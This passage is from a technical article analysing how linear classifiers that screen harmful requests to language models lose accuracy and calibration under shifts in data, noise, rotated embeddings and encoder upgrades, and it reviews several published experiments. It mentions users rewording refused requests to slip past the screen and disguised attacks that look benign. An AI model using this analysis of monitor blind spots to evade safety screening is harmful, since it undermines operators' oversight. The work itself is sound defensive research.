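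Suppose that distance is 3 and the operator trained the classifier on equal numbers of benign and harmful requests. The scores then have means of −4.5 and 4.5 and a standard deviation of 3, and the AUROC is Φ(9 ÷ √18) = 0.983. The operator sets the threshold at 2.48, which 1% of benign requests and 75% of harmful requests reach. In actual use, 1% of requests are harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, the classifier flags 75 of the 100 harmful ones and 99 of the 9,900 benign ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 43%.

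The table keeps the weights and the threshold fixed and changes the data. Except in the second row, 1% of requests are harmful.

| Change | AUROC | False positive rate | Recall | Precision | Correct slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% | 43% | 1 |
| Harmful share rises to 2% | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% | 60% | 1 |
| Both classes rise by half a standard deviation | 0.983 | 3.4% | 88% | 21% | 1 |
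| Only benign scores rise by half a standard deviation | 0.96 | 3.4% | 75% | 18% | 0.83 |
| Only harmful scores fall by one standard deviation | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% | 27% | 0.67 |
| Noise doubles both variances | 0.93 | 5.0% | 68% | 12% | 0.50 |
| The embeddings rotate by 30° | 0.97 | 1.7% | 68% | 29% | 0.87 |

Ranking, thresholds and calibration can fail separately because they depend on different combinations of the five numbers. The false positive rate depends on how far the benign mean lies below the threshold, measured in standard deviations, and recall depends on how far the harmful mean lies above it. AUROC depends on the distance between the two means, not on the threshold. The probabilities depend on all five numbers.

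Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) write in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that AUROC measures how well a score would perform after ideal recalibration, whereas a deployed model uses the score as it is. They add that a classifier can be miscalibrated almost everywhere and still make the best possible decisions, as long as its predicted probability crosses the operator's cutoff at the right place.

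### A change in the share of harmful requests

Prevalence shift leaves both bell curves alone and changes only the log prior odds in the intercept, so every score needs the same correction:

corrected score = *s* + log(new prior odds) − log(old prior odds)

*Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (2021) shows that the weights stay the same for logistic regression too. Going from balanced training data to 1% prevalence subtracts 4.6 from the score. A request at the threshold has a score of 2.48, which corresponds to a 92% probability of harm under balanced training. Its corrected score is −2.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 11%. The precision of 43% is higher because it averages over all flagged requests, many of which score well above the threshold.

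An operator who sets the threshold by false positive rate can leave it unchanged, but one who flags every request with a stated probability above 50% needs the correction. Without it, the cutoff is a score of 0, which flags 93% of harmful requests and 6.7% of benign ones. At 1% prevalence, this misclassifies 6.7% of all requests, whereas flagging nothing would misclassify only 1%. The correction raises the cutoff to 4.6, which lowers recall to 49% and the overall error rate to 0.6%.

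All this assumes that the extra harmful requests resemble the old ones. If a service drops its sign-up requirement and new users write cruder harmful requests than existing users did, the mean for harmful requests also moves.

### Both classes move together

If a new version of the encoder adds the same vector *a* to every embedding, every score changes by *w*ᵀ*a*. The gap and the variances stay the same, so AUROC and the correct slope do too. *Zero-Complement Extrapolation* (2026) states the equivalent result for logistic regression, where translating all inputs changes only the true intercept.

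Only the part of *a* that lies along the weights changes the scores. With 384 coordinates, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the weights. If the coordinates are rescaled so that each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a translation of 10 standard deviations in a random direction typically moves the scores by about half a standard deviation. A translation of half a standard deviation along the weights does the same. The distance the embeddings move is therefore a poor guide to the damage.

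In the example, a rise of half a standard deviation adds 1.5 to every score. Out of 10,000 requests, the classifier now flags 336 benign ones instead of 99, and 88 harmful ones instead of 75. An operator who tests only on known harmful requests would see an improvement. The false positive rate grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds, where the same rise takes a rate of 0.1% to 0.48%. As in the example with ten requests, subtracting 1.5 from every score restores the original performance exactly, and so does raising the threshold to 3.98.

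The calibration slope is still 1, although every predicted probability is now too high. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) found that 30 of 40 recent papers that used the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. A slope of 1 rules out probabilities that are too extreme or too moderate, but it does not rule out a constant error, which appears in the intercept.

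### The classes move closer together

When users of the new programming assistant ask about killing processes, benign scores rise and harmful scores don't change. If benign scores rise by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate is 3.4%, as before, but AUROC falls to 0.96. The classifier now raises 336 false alarms for every 75 harmful requests it catches.

The operator can bring the false positive rate back to 1% by raising the threshold to 3.98, but recall then falls to 57%. That is 18 percentage points lower than before the change at the same false positive rate, although AUROC fell by only 0.02. AUROC averages over all thresholds, and this operator uses one far out in the tail of the benign scores.

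AUROC is even less sensitive when the classes are far apart. In Shire and Kim's worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1% to 15% after a model update. If benign scores were Gaussian and their spread didn't change, they would have had to rise by about 1.3 standard deviations. The nearly constant AUROC doesn't show that harmful scores rose by the same amount, because if the classes started 5 standard deviations apart, this rise in benign scores alone would lower AUROC only from 0.9998 to 0.996, which is within the range that Shire and Kim observed.

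The smaller gap also makes the classifier overconfident. The gap between the means is now 7.5 and the variance is still 9, so the correct slope is 0.83. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of models that predict surgical risk, explains that a model with a slope below 1 might predict a risk near 100% for patients whose observed risk is 75%, and near 0% for patients whose observed risk is 25%. The intercept also changes, because the midpoint between the classes has moved up. At 1% prevalence, a request at the threshold now has a 4% chance of being harmful, down from 11%.

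This is still covariate shift because each text keeps its correct label. The probability of harm at a score of 2.48 has changed because many different texts share that score, and more of them are now harmless questions from programmers.

When users reword refused requests, the scores of harmful requests fall. If they fall by one standard deviation, recall drops from 75% to 37%. The false positive rate stays at 1%, so an operator who tracks only false alarms would not notice the change. The number of flags falls from 174 to 136 per 10,000 requests, which the operator could mistake for a drop in harmful requests.

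A calibration check near the threshold would also miss the error. The correct log-odds are now 1 + 0.67*s*, which equals the original score at *s* = 3, close to the threshold of 2.48. With balanced classes, the classifier assigns a request at the threshold a 92% probability of being harmful, and the true probability is 93%. The error is large only at lower scores, among the requests that the classifier lets through. At a score of 0, the classifier assigns a probability of 50%, but the true probability is 73%.

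### Noise and unequal spreads

Noise widens the bell curves without moving their centres. It might come from compressing the embeddings to save storage, or from users starting to mix several topics in one request. If the noise is independent of the rest of the score and doubles the score's variance in both classes, the false positive rate rises to 5% and recall falls to 68%.

When the variance within each class doubles and the gap between the class means stays the same, calibration suffers more than ranking. AUROC depends on the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation, which falls by 29%. The correct slope for converting scores to log-odds depends on the ratio of the gap to the variance, which halves. If the classes are balanced, a request that the classifier rates 99% likely to be harmful is now only 91% likely to be.

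If only one class spreads out, the correct log-odds contain a term in *s*², as in QDA, and a straight-line correction is no longer exact. Berta and colleagues give the coefficient of that term as

½ × (1 ÷ σ₀² − 1 ÷ σ₁²)

Suppose benign requests become more varied, so that the standard deviation of their scores grows by half while the mean stays at −4.5. The false positive rate rises to 6%. Because the coefficient of *s*² in the log-odds is negative, the probability of harm peaks at a score of 11.7, where it is 98% under balanced classes. It declines at higher scores because the harmful density falls proportionally faster there than the wider benign density.

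How much this matters in practice depends on the scores. In 2,184 experiments on tabular data, Berta and colleagues found that the quadratic correction reduced log loss, a penalty for wrong probabilities, by an average of 0.018. The straight-line correction reduced it by 0.015, so the simpler method gave most of the benefit. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer found nearly equal spreads in their speaker-recognition scores, and their closed-form slope and intercept calibrated the scores about as well as a fitted logistic regression did. They still advise against the formula as a general technique, because it is likely to fail when scores are not Gaussian.

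### Rotated embeddings

A rotation preserves every distance between embeddings, so the classes are as separable as before, but the old weights now point in the wrong direction. Suppose each class forms a round cloud, and the clouds rotate by an angle θ around the midpoint between the classes, in a plane that contains the weight vector. The gap between the mean scores then shrinks from 9 to 9 × cos θ, while the variance stays at 9. AUROC is still 0.97 at 30°, but falls to 0.86 at 60° and 0.5 at 90°, where the classifier flags 20% of both classes. Beyond 90°, harmful requests score lower on average than benign ones.

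If developers train a new version of an encoder from scratch, there is no particular reason to expect its coordinates to line up with the old ones, even when it represents the same information. With hundreds of coordinates, an arbitrary rotation nearly always leaves the old weights close to perpendicular to the new class difference.

A rotation around some other point also moves both classes together, which changes the false positive rate further. Real clouds are rarely round, so a rotation can also change the spread of their scores. In the earlier example of two coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, the weights of 2.78 and −2.22 cancel much of the noise that the coordinates share. After a quarter turn, the same weights add that noise up, and the variance of the scores grows eightfold.

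Rotation and noise can lower AUROC by similar amounts, but they require different responses. Retraining on the rotated vectors recovers the full separation of 3. Independent noise in the embeddings destroys information, so retraining a linear classifier can at best find a direction that the noise affects less.

### Policy changes and unlabelled data

Suppose a new policy permits half of the requests that used to count as harmful, in equal proportion at every score. The embeddings don't change, so the distribution of scores stays the same. The classifier still flags 174 of 10,000 requests, but only 37 or 38 of these flags are now correct. Precision falls from 43% to 22%, and the false positive rate rises to 1.4%.

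A monitor that uses only the requests cannot detect a change in how they are labelled. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of anything calculated from them. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) demonstrated this with fraud data by flipping labels until the recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%, while leaving the inputs unchanged. The monitoring system raised no alarm in any of five periods. That result was almost certain in advance, so the experiment illustrates the argument more than it tests it. Operators usually know when they have changed their own policy, but they can more easily miss a gradual change in how labellers interpret the same policy.

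Even when the scores do change, an operator without labels may be unable to tell prevalence shift from covariate shift, and the two can imply very different error rates. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can determine a classifier's accuracy on new data without labels or an assumption about the type of shift. The paper illustrates this with two Gaussian classes, and the argument also applies to the example here. The operator trained on balanced data and now sees scores that seem to come 99% from the lower bell curve and 1% from the upper one.

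If the cause is prevalence shift, then 1% of requests are harmful, precision is 43%, and recall is 75%. If the cause is covariate shift, and each score still corresponds to the same probability of harm as in training, then about 11% of requests are harmful. Precision is then 97%, but recall is 16%, because most harmful requests are among the many with low scores. Labeling a few dozen flagged requests would be enough to tell whether precision is 43% or 97%.

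Thresholds have the same problem. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers with a separate threshold for each class, calculated from that class's scores alone. A threshold for a 1% false positive rate is one example, since it depends only on benign scores. They prove that unlimited unlabelled data cannot determine such thresholds in general. With two classes and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 437 labelled benign requests from the new traffic to return a finite threshold for a 1% false positive rate. The impossibility result covers arbitrary shifts, and they stress that it does not rule out label-free methods when an operator has good reason to assume a particular kind of shift.

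When harmful requests are rare, the operator can also put an upper limit on the false positive rate without labelling any traffic. If the classifier flags 4.1% of all traffic and at least 95% of the traffic is benign, the false positive rate cannot exceed 4.3%. The operator cannot use unlabelled traffic to limit the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses in the same way.

### How far the numbers carry over to real scores

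The AUROC formula still works when scores are somewhat non-Gaussian. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, tested it on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, using records of 9,298 patients. The measured AUROC was 0.853 and the formula gave 0.849. In their simulations, the formula was very accurate up to an AUROC of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, but less accurate at the higher values that a usable request classifier needs.

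False positive rates at strict thresholds are more fragile because they depend entirely on the tail of the benign scores. If 1% of benign requests reach the threshold and all benign scores then rise by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate becomes 3.4% with Gaussian scores, 1.7% with the heavy-tailed *t*-distribution from the previous section, and 15% with scores spread evenly over a fixed range. An operator with a large sample of recent benign scores can avoid assuming a distribution by adding the shift to each score and counting how many reach the threshold.

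Theory does not determine the size of the shift, and half a standard deviation and 30° are only illustrative values. In the Gaussian example, a rise in benign scores of 0.05 standard deviations would increase the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%, which few operators would notice. A rise of two standard deviations would increase it to 37% and make the classifier unusable. Estimates of realistic shifts, and of the calibration loss they cause, therefore have to come from experiments and from datasets that the classifier has not seen.

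## Experiments on covariance and class shape

Researchers can test whether a covariance matrix is worth estimating by fitting a classifier to the same requests with and without it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues did this with their multi-layer LDA classifier, the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator. The method inverts each layer's covariance matrix with a ridge-type estimator, which is related to Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage, and gives many layers a weight of zero. They trained it on WildGuardMix, a public collection of plain and disguised prompts, and tested it on eight datasets, including WildGuardMix's test set.

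### Covariance weighting against plain distance

The comparison uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance instead of Mahalanobis distance. The classifier then favours the class whose mean is closer, regardless of how the data are spread. This amounts to LDA with α = 1, where the weights are the difference between the class means. The table gives the average F1 over the eight datasets for four language models.

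| Distance | Layers | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | last | 77.2 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 75.0 |
| Euclidean | several | 83.7 | 80.4 | 85.7 | 79.0 |
| Mahalanobis | last | 86.3 | 84.2 | 89.4 | 85.4 |
| Mahalanobis | several | 88.3 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 |

Covariance weighting adds between 5.8 and 10.4 points on the last layer alone. Using several layers as well adds only another 0.6 to 3.4 points, and most of that gain comes from not having to pick a layer. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues used the test results to pick the best single layer, it came within 0.9 points of the full method on every model.

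Covariance weighting helped in some tests but not all. On WildJailbreak, a dataset of disguised prompts, it raised the last-layer F1 by 12 to 17 points. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the multi-layer version scored higher with Euclidean distance on three of the four models, for example 76.0 against 72.9 with Llama.

A classifier can also get a fairly high average F1 on these datasets by flagging every prompt as harmful. Two of the eight datasets contain no benign prompts, so flagging everything scores 100 on both. In WildJailbreak, 2,000 of the 2,210 prompts are harmful, and flagging everything scores 95.0, slightly more than the 94.7 that the full method reached with Llama. Averaged over all eight datasets, flagging everything scores 70.8, and the Euclidean classifier with Llama scores only about six points more, at 77.2.

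F1 depends on the threshold as well as the direction. A nearest-mean rule puts the boundary halfway between the two means, and if that is the wrong place, F1 falls even when the classifier ranks prompts well. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it would help separate a poor direction from a poorly placed boundary, but the comparison of distances gives only F1.

Mohammad and Bayazıt ran a similar comparison, but the threshold matters less in theirs because a small neural network makes the final decision from the projections onto each layer's direction. With Llama, the average F1 was 86.3 for LDA directions, 85.8 for differences between the class means, and 77.2 for random directions. Using the class means alone thus gave 8.6 of the 9.1 points that LDA gained over random directions. Across three language models, LDA beat the mean difference by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

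Refitting the threshold may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but probably not all of it. The multi-layer version of Chrabąszcz and colleagues also learns weights on top of the distances, yet its results with Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance still differ by 4.4 to 7.2 points. Mohammad and Bayazıt also scale each hidden state to length 1 before projecting it, which by itself raised F1 by 1.2 to 1.5 points, more than covariance weighting did. The scaling may help by keeping unusually long vectors from getting extreme scores, though it does not make the data more Gaussian.

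The second study deserves less weight than the first. It reports an F1 of 96.4 for the guard model Llama-Guard-3 on WildJailbreak, where Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured 67.8. The two papers may calculate F1 differently, but a gap that large suggests an error in at least one of them.

### A misprint in the probability formula

Anyone who implements the method of Chrabąszcz and colleagues from the paper needs to check its formula for the probability of a class. Write *d*₀ and *d*₁ for the Mahalanobis distances from a request to the benign and harmful means. The paper prints

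P(harmful | *x*) = exp(*d*₁) ÷ (exp(*d*₀) + exp(*d*₁))

For Gaussian classes of equal size with a shared covariance matrix, the correct formula is

P(harmful | *x*) = exp(−½*d*₁²) ÷ (exp(−½*d*₀²) + exp(−½*d*₁²))

The printed version has the opposite sign, so it gives the higher probability to the class that is further away. This contradicts the paper's rule of choosing the nearest mean, so the sign is almost certainly a misprint.

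The printed formula also omits a square, which is less obvious. With the sign corrected, it gives log-odds of *d*₀ − *d*₁ instead of ½(*d*₀² − *d*₁²). Since *d*₀² − *d*₁² = (*d*₀ − *d*₁)(*d*₀ + *d*₁), this equals the correct log-odds divided by the average of the two distances. Both expressions are zero when the distances are equal, so the boundary is the same flat plane, but the probabilities are very different. In 4,096 coordinates, a typical request lies about 64 from its own class mean, because the squared distance averages one unit per coordinate. Dividing by about 64 would reduce correct log-odds of 4.5, or a 98.9% probability of harm, to 0.07, or 51.8%.

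The problem with the printed formula may not have affected the published scores, because the learned weights on each layer can undo a change of sign or scale. The code also probably computes the ordinary linear score, since the paper estimates that the classifier needs about 24 KB of memory per layer. That is enough for three vectors but not for a covariance matrix, which would take about 34 MB. But an operator who applied the printed formula to a single layer and used the probabilities directly would get nearly useless numbers.

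### Shrinkage and small training sets

Mohammad and Bayazıt compared four ways of inverting the covariance matrix. The first three columns show average F1 with the full training set, and the last shows F1 with 100 examples.

| Method | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 52.1 |
| Variances only, no correlations | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
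| Small fixed constant added to each variance | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 | 81.7 |
| Ledoit and Wolf's formula | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 79.6 |

In theory, omitting shrinkage should cause a large loss when examples are scarce. But the loss was almost as large with the full training set, at 25 to 27 points, and the Llama score of 61.3 is 16 points below that of random directions. Sampling error can make a direction as uninformative as a random one, but there is no obvious reason it would make it much worse. A more likely cause is a numerical failure, such as rounding errors when inverting a nearly singular matrix. The result is a good reason to use shrinkage, but it probably overstates the statistical benefit.

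The choice of shrinkage method matters much less. According to the paper's text, Ledoit and Wolf's formula has a particular advantage with 100 examples, but in the paper's figures the fixed constant is 2.1 points ahead. With the full training set, the formula leads by at most 0.4 points. Using the variances without the correlations did slightly worse than ignoring the covariance matrix altogether, so any gain from LDA in this experiment came from correlations between coordinates.

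The LDA directions were also stable. Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted them to five random samples, each containing 80% of the training data, and the average cosine similarity between directions was above 0.97 at every layer they checked, where 1 means parallel. The estimates therefore don't depend on a few examples. But any two of these samples share about 80% of their examples, so the result doesn't show that data from another source would give the same directions.

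Chrabąszcz and colleagues varied the size of the training set for their full method. With Llama, F1 was 82.7 with 100 examples, 86.2 with 1,000 and 88.1 with the full training set. The results with the smaller sets are good, given that even 1,000 examples are too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 4,096 coordinates well. With 1,000 examples, the sample matrix has no variance in at least 3,098 directions, so the ridge term has to supply it. In those directions, the classifier behaves much like the plain mean difference.

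The method's advantage over simpler classifiers was less consistent with little data. With Qwen and 100 examples, it scored 79.2, while one of the simpler classifiers scored 80.4. The paper describes these figures as averages over all eight datasets, but the simpler classifiers' scores with full training data match their scores on WildGuardMix alone. So the experiment probably measures how much data the method needs when test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts.

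### What survives a change of dataset

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also compared versions of their classifier trained on different datasets. One dataset, ToxicChat, consists of real user queries to a chatbot. With Llama, the classifier scored 83.7 on ToxicChat when they trained it on ToxicChat, but 69.2 when they trained it on WildGuardMix. Its score on WildGuardMix fell from 88.0 to 77.1 when they trained it on ToxicChat instead. These losses of 11 to 15 points are larger than the 9.1-point gain from covariance weighting on Llama's last layer.

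The method does not always outperform other hidden-state classifiers on unseen data, although the paper claims that it does so consistently. Five of the eight datasets were not used in any training run. On those five, the Llama version trained on ToxicChat averaged 85.5, while the better of two alternatives averaged 77.3. The OLMo2 version trained on Aegis, a dataset of conversations with human safety labels, averaged 83.4, while one alternative averaged 85.8. The methods differ in more than their use of the covariance matrix, so neither result isolates the matrix's effect.

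LDA and logistic regression can be compared more directly because both used the same last-layer hidden states. LDA's average F1 was 1.0 to 2.6 points higher on three models and 0.1 points lower on Mistral. Mohammad and Bayazıt found LDA ahead by 0.2 to 1.9 points on the same four models.

LDA's lead may come from prompts that differ from the training data. Chrabąszcz and colleagues list the results for individual datasets under the names of earlier methods, and the names change between tables, but one set of results has exactly the same averages as logistic regression. If this set is for logistic regression, then logistic regression slightly outperformed LDA on WildGuardMix's own test set on three of the four models, by up to 0.9 points, but on the other seven datasets LDA led by 1.2 to 3.0 points on three models and trailed by 0.1 on Mistral.

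Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, found a similar pattern with class means. They used nine language models and seven safety benchmarks. At each layer, one method compared a prompt's Euclidean distances to the two class means, and another computed a logistic regression score. In both methods, a final classifier combined summaries of these scores across layers. They trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, holding out each benchmark in turn. Before comparing the methods, they chose BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as a hard subset.

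| Test | Distance to class means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, same benchmarks as training | 0.883 | 0.950 |
| AUROC, unseen benchmark, average of seven | 0.874 | 0.882 |
| AUROC, unseen benchmark, hard three | 0.837 | 0.825 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate, hard three | 37.5% | 33.8% |

Logistic regression's large lead on familiar benchmarks nearly disappears on unseen ones, and on the three hard benchmarks, classifying by distance to the class means does slightly better. That advantage varies by benchmark. In a related test, Sim and Park projected hidden states onto the difference between the class means instead of measuring distances. This gave an AUROC of 0.877 on unseen ToxicChat prompts, against 0.799 for logistic regression. On DoNotAnswer, logistic regression did better, with 0.933 against 0.868.

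They also report that logistic regression kept only 31% of its class separation on the hard benchmarks, while the class-mean methods kept over 90%. These percentages exaggerate the difference. Logistic regression starts from a separation of 2.80 standard deviations on its training data, but with thousands of coordinates, some of that separation is due to overfitting and would disappear on any new prompts. On the unseen benchmarks, the separations were 0.85 for logistic regression and 0.95 for the mean difference.

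A simpler direction might last longer because LDA and logistic regression both exploit correlations in the training data, and those correlations can change. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, LDA subtracts the second to cancel shared noise and has an error rate of 20%, compared with 31% for the mean difference. Suppose new requests have the same class means and variances, but the two coordinates are no longer correlated. Subtracting the second coordinate now only adds noise, which raises LDA's error rate to 35%, while the mean difference's error rate stays at 31%.

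LDA with partial shrinkage lies between these two extremes, so more shrinkage might make it somewhat less accurate on familiar requests but more stable on new ones. Sim and Park did not include a covariance-weighted method, so their results don't test this. Their results also don't contradict the benefit that Chrabąszcz and colleagues found from covariance weighting on mostly unseen datasets, because logistic regression estimates its weights differently. An operator could test the idea by choosing α on a dataset not used in training, instead of using Ledoit and Wolf's formula.

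### Separate covariance matrices and multiple topics

All the LDA results so far are based on the assumption that harmful and benign requests have the same covariance matrix. Chrabąszcz and colleagues made this assumption to save memory. With a shared matrix, the full method needs at most 768 KB on Llama-8B, while separate matrices for the two classes at all 32 layers would take about 2.1 GB. They never compare the shared matrix with separate ones, even in the appendices, so their experiments don't show how much sharing reduces accuracy.

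*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class. To make this feasible, it first projects the hidden states into fewer dimensions, and it adds a constant to each variance before inverting the matrices. A matrix for 50 coordinates, for example, has only 1,275 distinct entries. The method fits the classes to 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. Its score at each layer is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the benign mean minus the squared distance to the malicious mean. This is twice the QDA score, apart from a constant that the threshold can absorb.

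TrajGuard applies this score to the tokens that the language model generates, not to the user's request. It averages the scores over several layers and recent tokens. If the average stays high for three tokens in a row, it asks a language model to judge the conversation. The whole system stopped an average of 95% of attacks across 12 attack methods, with a false positive rate below 1.5%. That result depends on the averaging and the language-model judge as much as on the covariance matrices.

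One of its findings, about disguised attacks, is relevant to request screening. At the end of the prompt, their hidden states often overlapped with those of benign requests, and they moved towards the malicious class only as the model wrote its answer. Giving each class its own covariance matrix was evidently not enough to detect these attacks from the prompt alone. However, the training instructions for the two classes, unlike WildGuardMix, included no disguised attacks, so the choice of training data may matter more here than the shape of the classes.

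Harmful requests can also fit a single Gaussian poorly because they cover many topics. Chrabąszcz and colleagues counted the WildGuardMix prompts that their method misclassified with all four language models. These were 24% of the prompts about social stereotypes and 17% of those about fraud and other illegal activities, but 0% of those about violence and cyberattacks. This resembles the earlier example in which LDA caught most fraud requests and missed most stalking requests. The researchers point out that human annotators often disagree about the categories with the most errors, so ambiguous labels could also explain the differences.

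They also trained a version with 15 classes, one benign and 14 harmful, which gives each topic its own mean. With Llama, it distinguished harmful from benign prompts with 82.8% accuracy. The two-class version's F1 of 88.0 on the same test set implies an accuracy of at least 87.9%, so splitting the harmful class seems to have made the classifier worse.

That may result from how the classifier turns the 15 classes into a decision. If it picks the single most likely class, it labels a prompt with a 30% probability of being benign as benign whenever no harmful category exceeds 30%, even though the 14 harmful categories total 70%. Adding up the harmful probabilities first would avoid this. Rare categories also provide few examples for estimating a mean.

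### Modelling only benign requests

An operator could avoid assumptions about harmful requests by fitting a Gaussian to benign requests alone and flagging anything too far from their mean. This works reasonably well in the earlier one-coordinate example, where harmful requests spread twice as widely as benign ones. At a 1% false positive rate, the operator flags everything more than 2.58 standard deviations from the benign mean. This catches 59% of harmful requests, compared with 63% for a single threshold, including the requests at −4 that LDA classifies as safe.

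The result can be very different with many coordinates. Suppose the benign and harmful classes have 384 coordinates, share a covariance matrix, and have means a Mahalanobis distance of 3 apart. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the benign mean averages 384 for benign requests, with a standard deviation of about 28, and 393 for harmful ones. The two distributions overlap almost completely, so at a 1% false positive rate, a threshold on this distance catches only about 2% of harmful requests, whereas LDA catches 75%. The distance does worse because it includes noise from all 384 coordinates, while LDA measures only along the one direction in which the classes differ.

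Benign-only modelling therefore works only if harmful requests are unusual in many directions at once, or if the representation has few dimensions. It also cannot distinguish a new harm topic from a new benign one. When the company launches its programming assistant, the questions about killing processes could be as far from the old benign mean as requests involving a new kind of scam.

### Testing the Gaussian assumption directly

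High accuracy does not show that the classes are Gaussian or share a covariance matrix. Neither Chrabąszcz and colleagues nor Mohammad and Bayazıt test either assumption. LDA's small lead over logistic regression is only indirect evidence for them, because it could come from shrinkage or the choice of test sets. Failing a test would not be conclusive either, as Xue and Titterington's results showed.

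Testing the assumptions on the scores is more useful, because the operator uses only the scores to make decisions. The test needs labelled requests that were not used in training. The operator can check whether benign and harmful scores have the same variance, and whether the gap between their means equals that variance. A smaller gap means that the classifier is overconfident, which sampling error can cause even when the assumptions hold. Different variances mean that the classes do not share a covariance matrix.

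The classes can have equal score variances even if their covariance matrices differ in other directions. To check those directions, the operator can project the embeddings into a few dozen dimensions, fit LDA and QDA there, and compare their log loss on the labelled sample. The projection may discard directions in which the classes differ, and the check would then miss those differences. The check also covers only the kinds of requests in the sample, and the operator has to repeat it when the requests or the embedding model change.

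## Experiments that change the embedding model

An operator who upgrades the embedding model has to decide whether to keep the old classifier. Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results. In the first, seemingly tiny changes to the embeddings made a toxicity classifier no better than chance. In the second, classifiers for unsafe requests ranked prompts about as well on a new model as on the old one, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35°. The first study changed the embeddings artificially, while the second used real successor models. That difference doesn't fully explain the conflict, because the first study's results are hard to reconcile with its own formulas.

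### A reported collapse

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection of about 1.8 million news-site comments that crowdworkers rated for toxicity. They embedded the comments with two open language models, Qwen-0.6B and Qwen-4B-Instruct, using the hidden state at the last token, scaled to length 1. They fitted logistic regression to 7,000 comments, kept 1,000 for validation and tested on the other 2,000. On unchanged embeddings, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90.

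They then changed the test embeddings in three ways, scaled the results back to length 1, and left the classifier unchanged. To imitate training noise or the rounding errors of quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits), they added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. To imitate fine-tuning, they added one fixed vector of length σ to every embedding. To imitate a change of architecture, they mixed each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself, in a proportion that grew with σ.

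AUROC fell by less than 5% for σ below 0.01 but was close to 0.50 above 0.02. It was 0.4975 at σ = 0.028 and stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 up to σ = 0.10. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8, and ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6%. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily miss this failure. All three kinds of change had about the same effect, with AUROC between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest size.

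### Checking the arithmetic

According to the abstract, a change of size 0.02 turns an embedding by about 1°. That is correct for the fixed vector, since adding a vector of length 0.02 to one of length 1 turns it by at most 1.1°. But the noise adds about 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is 0.02 × √896 = 0.60. A random vector in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 31°. Noise of about 0.0006 per coordinate would turn it by 1°.

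The paper's appendix explains the collapse with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared score divided by the variance the noise adds to it. For an assumed typical score of about 1 and a weight vector of length √896, the noise adds a variance of 896 × 0.02² ≈ 0.36, which gives a ratio of 2.79. According to the appendix, classification degrades to chance below a ratio of about 3.

The AUROC formula for two bell curves gives a much smaller loss. If AUROC starts at 0.85 and the average squared score is 1, the class means are 1.18 apart and each class has a variance of 0.65. The noise raises the variance to 1.01, and AUROC becomes

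Φ(1.18 ÷ √(2 × 1.01)) = 0.80

The noise would have to add a variance of about 280, more than 700 times the paper's estimate, to lower AUROC to 0.52. With 2,000 test comments, an AUROC of 0.52 is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Longer weights than the paper assumes would not produce such a sudden collapse. The fitted weights could be longer, because a classifier can put large weights on directions in which the training embeddings barely vary, as LDA does without shrinkage, and those weights amplify noise in these directions. But doubling σ only doubles the standard deviation of the noise in the score. If AUROC fell by less than 5% at σ = 0.01, the bell-curve formula puts it above 0.7 at σ = 0.02, whatever the length of the weights.

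The result for the fixed vector is even harder to explain, because shifting all scores by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged. Scaling the embeddings back to length 1 can change AUROC slightly, because it divides each embedding by a slightly different number. But even at σ = 0.15, these numbers typically differ by only about half a percent, so AUROC should barely change.

The table compares the calculation with the reported results. It assumes a starting AUROC of 0.85 and the paper's own estimate of the weights.

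| Change to the embeddings | σ | Angle by which an embedding turns | Calculated AUROC | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.02 | 31° | 0.80 | about 0.50 |
| Random noise | 0.15 | 77° | 0.57 | 0.46 to 0.52 |
| Same vector added to all | 0.15 | 9° | 0.85 | 0.46 to 0.52 |
| Mixing with a rotated copy | 0.15 | 14° | 0.84 | 0.46 to 0.52 |

The calculation does not identify the source of the discrepancy. Measuring the length of the fitted weights and the angle between each embedding before and after the change would help find it.

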